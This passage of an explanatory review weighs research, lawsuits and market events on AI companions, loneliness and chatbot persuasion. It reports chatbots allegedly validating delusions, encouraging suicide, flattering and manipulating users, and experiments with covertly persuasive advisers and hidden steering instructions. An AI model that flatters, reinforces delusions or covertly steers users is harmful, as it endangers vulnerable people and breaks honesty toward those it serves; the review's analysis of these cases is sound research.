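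- For people with other main purposes, well-being rose by 0.30 with each unit of intensity.
- For people who came mainly for companionship, it changed by 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, or practically nothing.

The gap widened because intensive use went with higher well-being among everyone else. More worryingly, willingness to disclose personal matters went with lower well-being among companionship users (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30), though with slightly higher well-being among other users (0.08). Both results depend on the roughly 130 people (12%) who chose companionship as their main purpose. The researchers detected neither result when they identified companionship from people's descriptions.

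The chats suggest that the pattern may often reflect reverse causation, in which low well-being comes first and leads people both to seek a companion and to tell it more. In conversations with a lot of disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad", a hardship the chatbot did not cause, and anxiously asked whether it could become a "pretend parent".

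### Small social networks

People with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to use chatbots for companionship and more willing to disclose personal matters. This fits the idea that people use chatbots to make up for missing human company. But single people were 5 percentage points less likely than others to give companionship as their main purpose, which fits that idea less well.

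Network size was more strongly linked to well-being than companionship was, at about 0.5 points per unit on the network scale. When Zhang and colleagues controlled for network size but not intensity, the difference for people who came mainly for companionship was only 0.22 and barely distinguishable from zero. Some of the original gap may therefore reflect people's lives before they started using the app.

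Zhang and colleagues found no sign that having a small social network matters less to people who use a chatbot for companionship, as it would if chatbots could replace missing friends. They conclude that any such effect is too small to matter, but their confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.28, so some benefit for isolated people remains possible.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) claims more than the data support, since a single survey can't show that anything got worse. The article quotes Zhang, who compares AI companionship to a "social snack" that relieves loneliness for a while without providing what people need in the long run. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it requires following people over time.

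A German survey of nearly 3,300 adults has the same limitation. The University of Hamburg's health economics centre (HCHE, 2025) reports that people who had personal conversations with AI at least weekly were lonelier and more isolated than those who never did. The link was strongest among men and young people.

### Following people for a year

Asking the same people twice helps to show whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the other way round. A typical analysis fits two equations:

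later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = *c* × earlier chatbot use + *d* × earlier loneliness

If *b* is above zero, heavy users became lonelier than light users who had been equally lonely at the start. If *d* is above zero, lonely people went on to use chatbots more than others who had started with the same level of use. Both can be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other.

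Even with two surveys, *b* can be positive when the chatbot has no effect. For example, a marriage that is already failing at the first survey may lead someone to use a chatbot more right away but make them lonelier only later. Two surveys also make it hard to tell a change within one person from a lasting difference between people. Three or more surveys help with the second problem, but only random assignment deals properly with the first.

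*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), by Folk and Dunn, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They found some evidence that social use of chatbots and loneliness each predict the other, but on different measures. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use predicted increased loneliness. On a broader, more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later increased their use, but use did not detectably reduce connection.

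This is weak evidence for a vicious circle, because each half depends on a different measure. A single question about isolation may detect changes that a broad scale is slow to register, but the answers also depend more on how someone feels that day. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

### Less time with other people

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed up their Character.AI survey in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 users and then 439 of them again, about a year later on average. Most of those who dropped out had left Prolific, so the researchers could no longer contact them. More intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure but may have missed others.

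People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and by then they also used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number whose descriptions suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. Those who had originally come for companionship later used chatbots more intensively.

According to the paper's subtitle, sustained companionship predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction". The evidence for this is that, at the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others in person had lower well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives −0.02, so someone one standard deviation higher in intensity would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being by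 this route.

The order of events is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with others in person only in the second survey, when they also measured current chatbot use and well-being. Some people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of others.

The two surveys can better test whether use at the start predicts well-being a year later, controlling for initial well-being. There was no detectable direct link for intensity of use (−0.03), companionship or disclosure. Adding the indirect link through continued use brings the total for intensity to about −0.06 standard deviations. This small average is consistent with larger harms to some users and benefits to others.

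The randomised trial in which Americans gave up AI assistants for two weeks is stronger evidence than this study that chatbots displace human company. However, most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than for company.

### Relief from loneliness

In a June 2026 Pew survey, 39% of US adults said that chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said that they do more to help (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). Many respondents had probably never used a chatbot this way. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people about their own lives, few said that chatbots affected their happiness or relationships for better or worse, while three in ten said that chatbots made them more productive.

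Experiments on short-term relief are more favourable to AI companions than public opinion is. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises comparisons from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues. In these studies, talking to a companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

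The comparison with the task-based assistant is the most relevant to humanlike features because people in both groups were chatting to a machine, so conversation alone can't explain the relief. But a companion and a task-based assistant also differ in what they talk about and how much support they offer, so a warm manner may be only part of the reason.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also raises a doubt about the Canadian trial in which texting another student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The students had briefly met their human partners in person before texting, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, so the trial may have given the human partners an extra advantage.

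Another study found that, over six weeks, college students given a companion designed to support well-being improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students without it. An app built for this purpose may work better than one built for romance or entertainment. Students who know they have a wellness app may also feel better because they expect to, and a comparison with no app can't rule that out.

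In interviews for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults with romantic AI companions said the companions had helped them through an emotional breakdown before an exam and the end of a close friendship. One man sees a therapist twice a week and uses Kindroid, a companion app, when he has an autistic meltdown between sessions, and his family tell him to use it. A woman said her companion made her more emotionally stable and helped her keep taking her medication.

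These accounts show why the correlations are hard to interpret. In a survey, the man with the therapist might appear as a companionship user who discloses a lot and has low well-being, even if Kindroid makes his worst evenings better. The accounts can't show how often companions help, however.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research on social media posts, which suggests that companions can comfort users at first but distress them later. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, stresses that the effects depend heavily on context. People who post about their companions are unlikely to be typical users, and their posts may change because of other changes in their lives.

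### Attachment or addiction?

Researchers disagree about what to call a strong bond with a chatbot. In psychology, an attachment figure is usually someone a person wants to be near, turns to for comfort, draws confidence from and misses when they are apart. An addiction involves losing control over a habit and continuing it despite harm. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concluded that the 12 studies it covered did not show either attachment or addiction.

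The evidence that AI companions comfort their users is fairly good. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* counts relief of loneliness as a sign that a companion can be a "safe haven", attachment researchers' term for a source of comfort in distress. But people can also find comfort in a favourite film, so comfort alone doesn't establish attachment.

Missing a companion is a more specific sign. In the British trial, people who chose to say goodbye to their chatbot had rated their sadness at the end of the week's conversations at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 for those who left without saying goodbye. The sadness ratings therefore corresponded to a difference in behaviour. Sadder participants were also more interested in future AI companionship, though both ratings could reflect a general liking for chatbots.

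Service outages show how users react when they lose access without warning. AISI studied a Reddit forum for Character.AI users with about 2.5 million members, where people normally wrote about 33 posts an hour. During one outage, posting rose to more than 30 times the average. Many posts described anxiety, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities, which resemble symptoms of withdrawal.

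Some users clearly depend on the service, but we can't tell from the posts what proportion do. People who weren't bothered had no reason to write, and many of those who did may have been joking or just asking whether the site was down. An outage of a popular game could cause a similar surge of posts. Similar doubts apply when people call themselves "addicted". Kirk and colleagues cite a finding that half of Americans say they are addicted to their phones.

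Kirk and colleagues think their results differ from a typical addiction in two ways. A larger dose of an addictive drug usually strengthens dependence, but the warmest chatbot in their trial produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. They also found no clear harm to health that people ignored to keep using the chatbot. They think the problem may be better described as displacement, in which heavy use crowds out healthier activities, as it can with social media. They add that their participants were ordinary adults and that some vulnerable users may develop a more dangerous pattern of use.

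Records of who stops using a companion also suggest that strong attachment is not common among people who use one for companionship, since strongly attached users should be more reluctant to leave. In the year-long study of Character.AI, 108 of the 439 people who returned to the study, about one in four, had stopped using the service. Intensive users were more likely to continue, but people who had come for companionship, or who told the characters more about themselves, were not.

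Habit may explain continued use better than attachment does, but the departure of a quarter of users is weak evidence of why the rest stayed. A better test would randomly block a companion app for some of its heavy users and record how distressed they became, how long the distress lasted, and whether they tried to get around the block. The trial that blocked AI assistants could not settle the question because its participants seldom used the assistants for company.

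## Deaths, lawsuits and grief over changed chatbots

Suicide and psychosis are too rare for a month-long trial or a survey of a thousand people to show whether chatbots contribute to them. The evidence comes mainly from lawsuits, doctors' reports and news coverage, most of which concern one person.

### What a single case can show

A case report can show that an outcome is possible, but not how common it is. Surviving chat records may also show how it happened, such as whether a chatbot deepened someone's despair or urged them to get help. They can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

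So many people use chatbots that coincidence is a serious problem when judging whether a chatbot contributed to a death. ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025, according to a plaintiffs' petition accompanying the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. If these users were typical, about 9,500 would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some would have told it about their distress.

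By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, about 95 more people would die each year, far too few to notice in national statistics.

Lawsuits are also a one-sided sample. If a chatbot persuaded someone to phone a friend, that person has no reason to sue. In the cases that are filed, the lawyers on each side choose which parts of a conversation to quote.

### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

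In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, alleging that the app had shown their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence.

Character.AI agreed to settle five cases in early 2026, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). No court ruled on whether the chatbot caused any of the deaths.

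The best-known case against OpenAI is that of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16. His family sued in August 2025, alleging wrongful death, negligence and a defective product, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

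Neither point settles the matter. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still make things worse in the rest of the conversation. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger without the chatbot, but they may also have made him easier to harm.

In February 2026 a California judge grouped 12 cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, so that one court could handle their shared questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original petition allege wrongful death. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 years old. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Raine's father opposed it.

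Another of the 12 cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, a former technology worker named Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The suit on behalf of her estate is in the Californian group. Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

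OpenAI asked the federal court to wait for the state case, but the judge refused in April 2026. One reason, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, was that what OpenAI knew about the risk of users harming others may have differed from what it knew about the risk of users harming themselves.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints filed against OpenAI in two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, after a similar suit by Florida in June. Four came from individuals, and one was a proposed class action over children's data.

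All of these cases are still at an early stage. The judge overseeing the Californian group approved the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers only in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No verdict is known in any of the cases, so the claims about what ChatGPT did to these people remain allegations.

### Which features the plaintiffs blame

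The Californian petition alleges that five features of ChatGPT made users psychologically dependent: its memory of intimate details, mannerisms that suggest human empathy, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. It also alleges that ChatGPT often failed to recognise acute distress or delusions.

The mannerisms are clearly humanlike, and sycophancy is partly so. Constant availability, if anything, makes chatbots less like people, since no friend answers at every hour. Failing to detect that someone is in danger is a different kind of fault, which a more capable model or better safeguards might correct without making the chatbot less friendly. The Raine complaint is partly about this kind of fault. It alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

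The complaints also differ in how much they depend on the chatbot's humanlike manner. In Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, the plaintiff's lawyers allege that ChatGPT manipulated 26-year-old Joshua Enneking over several months, and stress its affection, flattery and empathy.

Mathias Habib died at 15. His parents' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental illness, and that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT over about three months convinced him that he could not have a good life. If that account is right, the arguments themselves may have harmed him more than any show of warmth. Another of the firm's clients, Garrett Works, reportedly wanted an authoritative source of information, so he may have trusted ChatGPT because it seemed competent.

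Because ChatGPT combined all these features, no single case can show which of them mattered. The month-long British trial tested some of them separately and found that memory had little effect on attachment and that warmth had no detectable effect on average health. But a trial of 2,000 people can't rule out a harm that affects one user in 100,000.

The states' suits concern humanlike features, agentic features and capability. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite sycophancy and imitating human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. The states also complain of dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, which are failures of accuracy, and of agents that committed computer crimes. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

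However, the states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. They might therefore win without showing that a humanlike manner harmed anyone, so a victory would be weak evidence about the effects of humanlike design.

### Delusions that chatbots reinforced

Several of the suits allege "AI-induced psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, which often includes delusions, or false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them. Mariah Hill, one of the plaintiffs in October 2026, had longed to communicate with a loved one who had died. According to Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT exploited that longing over several months until she became psychotic. She is now recovering.

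In 2025, Joseph Pierre and fellow psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, reported a similar case, in which a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In the chat records, the chatbot told her she was not crazy. But she had also been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The doctors could document that the chatbot had encouraged the delusion, but not that she would have stayed well without the chatbot.

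*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draws on the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Chatbots' claims to be sentient and expressions of romantic interest were more common in longer conversations. This fits the idea that a humanlike manner keeps people talking, but longer conversations may also give chatbots more chances to say such things. The logs also can't show how often chatbots say these things to people who come to no harm.

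The experiments on sycophancy suggest how a chatbot could strengthen a delusion. Someone who mistakes agreement for independent evidence grows more certain each time the chatbot agrees, however neutral its tone. But the experiments dealt with ordinary quarrels and number puzzles, and the participants were not ill. A person who is becoming psychotic may also find confirmation in a television programme or a stranger's glance, but a chatbot can answer questions about the delusion and add to it.

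The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. That would be about 490,000 people a week, based on the 700 million weekly users the company reported that August.

That figure includes people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT, and probably some who were writing fiction or were not ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people worldwide, so we should expect a large number of users to have psychosis. The estimate gives a rough idea of how many vulnerable people a company's choices might affect. To find out how many people chatbots make ill, researchers would have to compare new cases among similar people who do and don't use them.

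### When a company changes the chatbot

Companies sometimes change a chatbot's personality for all users at once. Researchers call this a natural experiment because it resembles a treatment they did not assign. It is especially useful here if the new version is at least as capable as the old one, because users then lose a familiar personality without losing capability.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of two such changes, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than the model it replaced. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before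 and after each change.

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points on the Replika forum and 13 on the ChatGPT forum. Some must have been ordinary complaints about bugs or about losing a paid service. But posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Those who also mentioned mental health used terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

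The ChatGPT change is a better test of the claim than the Replika change. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on most standard tests of capability, so if users had cared only about skill, the new model should have pleased them. Replika removed an activity as well as changing the chatbot's manner, so its users could have been angry about either.

Even so, the results can't show that humanlike features matter more than capability to most users. The percentages describe posts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to write one. De Freitas expects people who post on Reddit to react more strongly than average, and says the researchers don't know how much the reactions depend on traits such as having few offline friends. The study also measured language, which is much less reliable than a diagnosis.

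De Freitas doesn't regard attachment to an AI as a problem in itself, since it can give people a sense of security. He thinks the risk is that it makes them vulnerable to the company's decisions. People who benefit from a companion's support have more to lose when the company changes the companion.

Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied people in that position. They analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 75,000 members, most of whom have companions on ChatGPT. They also surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. Participants found changes by AI companies more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public. These volunteers came mainly from companion communities, so they probably care more about their chatbots than most users do.

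Some of these users tried to restore a companion by instructing the new model how to behave, or by moving the companion to another company's product. This suggests that a persona is partly separable from the model behind it. But they also say that a change of model matters a lot, which suggests that some of the companion is lost in the move.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined online communities of companion users and found that people's reactions to losing a chatbot depended on how much agency they attributed to it, how final the ending seemed and how far they anthropomorphised it. No platform had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

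### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days after users protested. It permanently withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and users protested again.

OpenAI said before the final withdrawal that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that means 0.1% of all ChatGPT users, it would be several hundred thousand people. Nobody knows how many of them were attached to its personality rather than liking its writing style or having built their work around it. The remaining users didn't necessarily prefer the newer models, because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o and most people never change the default.

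The great majority of users accepted a more capable and less flattering model, or at least kept using it. A small minority, still large in absolute numbers, cared enough about the old model to keep selecting it for months.

Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's persona and its sycophancy, which OpenAI later tried to reduce, may have led users to form deeper bonds with the model than its developers intended. Keeping the model meant OpenAI would also keep behaviour that the lawsuits blame for deaths, but removing the model distressed people who depended on it.

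### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) reports that the company put its assets and its liabilities each at $50 million to $100 million.

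The company still had more than 20 million users a month, according to state attorneys general cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. It didn't say how much each had contributed.

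Character.AI's safety changes may also have reduced its income. After the lawsuits, the company stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters and offered them one-time stories and videos instead. Egypt Independent notes that it was also competing with much larger rivals, including ChatGPT and Gemini.

The company announced the result of its auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, and plans to keep the service running. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, before both founders left for Google.

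The sale was not yet final in early December. The bankruptcy court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month. Existing adult users would keep their characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 would not transfer to the new owner.

The state attorneys general had told the court in October that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. They did not object in that notice but reserved the right to do so later.

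A dedicated companion company can therefore fail while millions of people still want its product. One reason may be that conversation is expensive to provide and hard to charge for. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant can spread the cost of its models over office work, programming and other uses, while Character.AI had to cover that cost from entertainment alone. However, its legal troubles make it a poor guide to other companion apps, and a buyer willing to pay $32 million presumably thinks the business can survive.

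Companion use doesn't depend on such companies. Boles cites a 2026 poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. That category is much broader than companionship, but many of the people it covers use general-purpose assistants.

The makers of those assistants have hesitated to serve this market openly. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow mature content for adults who verified their age, then abandoned the plan in March 2026. Lee and colleagues report that concerns about emotional over-attachment and related harms were part of the reason. People still form relationships with ChatGPT.

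## How the effects compare with those of capability

A comparison of the effects of humanlike or agentic features with those of capability has to start with a single outcome. Political persuasion is the best one, because experiments have varied many possible causes and measured the effect of each by how much people's opinions changed.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

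| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |
| Sending the reply that a scoring model rates most persuasive (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

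A model's scale, meaning the amount of computing power used to train it, is a rough measure of its capability. The estimate of 1.59 points covers all the models. The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way. Commercial models showed no reliable trend, probably because their makers post-train them so differently. The newer version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5, though outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 took more than five times as much computing power to train.

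The estimate for scale amounts to a simple formula:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

A hundredfold increase in computing power would therefore add about 3.2 points. The two versions of GPT-4o, which were of about the same scale, differed by 3.50 points. A developer would need roughly 160 times as much computing power to match that gap, if the trend continued that far.

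Post-training shapes a model's manner, but it also teaches the model to reason, follow instructions and choose what to include in an answer. Some of this is capability by any reasonable definition. A finding that post-training matters more than scale therefore does not show whether the model became more persuasive by seeming more human or by arguing better.

The evidence suggests that the models persuaded people mostly through the content of their arguments. Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points in persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. "Deep canvassing", in which a campaigner draws out people's own experiences and listens without judging, did worse than simply telling the model to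 be persuasive. If the models persuaded people mainly through humanlike features, this more personal approach should have done better.

The newer GPT-4o made more claims than the older version, but the share that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. That makes its extra persuasiveness an odd sort of capability. The false claims don't seem to have caused it, though. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become detectably more persuasive.

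One partly humanlike feature, conversation, did make the models more persuasive. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Conversation makes a machine seem more like a person, but it also lets the machine answer objections and add facts, and the experiments didn't separate these explanations.

### AI against expert persuaders

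In the later study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI model or a human, without being told which. The AI moved political opinions more than every group of humans did. It beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6.

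The most useful evidence for this comparison comes from an experiment that limited the AI's speed and message length. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When some of the AI models had to write at about human length and speed, they lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI.

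The slower models also seemed more human, by 7.5 points out of 100, so the change that made the AI more humanlike made it less persuasive. The slower models made far fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37, so this doesn't show that seeming human reduces persuasion. But any advantage from seeming human was too small to make up for the lost information. Writing a lot of relevant material quickly is part of being capable at this task, so the result favours capability.

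The human persuaders' methods fit this explanation. They reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. After adjustment for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders showed no detectable difference in persuasiveness.

Changing what people do may work differently from changing their opinions. In the same study, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on empathy and every other measure, so its manner could have contributed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also found sizeable effects on behaviour, though the later paper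 reports that information-dense conversations there were less effective at producing action. The case for information as the main cause is therefore much stronger for opinions than for behaviour.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

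### Voices, labels and refusals

Experiments that change only how a persuader seems have found mixed and mostly small effects. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in calls to 4,300 American adults, an AI caller was about equally persuasive with a male or a female voice. Both voices were humanlike, so the calls don't show how persuasive a plainly mechanical voice would have been. By contrast, *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (University of Cincinnati, 2026) describes research in which voices similar to the listener's own increased persuasion.

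People may even resist a machine less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed their partner was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in arguing with something whose position they thought was fixed.

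Labels had no such effect on written messages. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people*, reports that more than 1,500 Americans were just as persuaded by policy messages labelled as written by AI as by those labelled as written by a human expert. The two results are compatible, since a reader has nobody to argue with. People's beliefs about a machine's purpose may matter more than whether they know it is a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive.

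A developer's rules can also matter more than a model's persuasive skill. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with models that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Telling the models to give only accurate information sharply reduced their ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

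Comparisons between finished products are harder to interpret. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But the products differ in knowledge, tone and willingness to argue, so we can't tell from the ranking which of these mattered.

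### Getting people to listen

The participants in all of these experiments had agreed to take part in a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people one of three chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up. The other two groups had ordinary chatbots, but one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

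Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert effect may have been small because people who mostly ask about recipes and spreadsheets give a chatbot few openings to discuss tax. The experiment varied how the chatbot argued, not its persona or capability, and the difference was larger than almost any effect of scale or style on opinions.

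The results differ for advice about an immediate choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about a purchase or an emotional problem. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, such as avoiding the problem or buying a product that didn't exist. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems, but 76% to 87% of people still called them helpful. Participants had come for a recommendation, which users in the eight-week experiment usually had not.

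Outside experiments, there is little sign so far that persuasive AI has changed elections. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect elections and AI-generated advertisements are not conversations. The response to one campaign's AI text messages is more telling, as only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* adds that campaigns used such messages to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Simon (2026) likewise thinks, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence.

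A rough calculation shows how much the low response rate matters. If everyone who replied to the campaign moved by 13 points, about as much as in the experiments with expert persuaders, a 1.7% response rate would make the average effect on all the voters contacted 0.22 points. A model twice as persuasive would raise that to 0.44. But a friendlier opening message that brought the response rate to 5% would raise it to 0.65, even with the original model.

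Humanlike features seem to add little to an argument once someone is listening, but they could still matter for persuasion by affecting how often and how long people listen. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, for example, people used a chatbot for longer when it had an engaging voice. Nobody has yet tested whether such extra time leads to more persuasion.

### A day's warning of a hurricane

Some effects of AI's capabilities require no persona and very little autonomy. In hurricane forecasting, for example, people issue warnings in much the same form whichever model they consult.

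The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September the model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the centre's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and their strength about equally well. Part of one season is a small sample, but the average gain of a day doesn't depend on that season alone.

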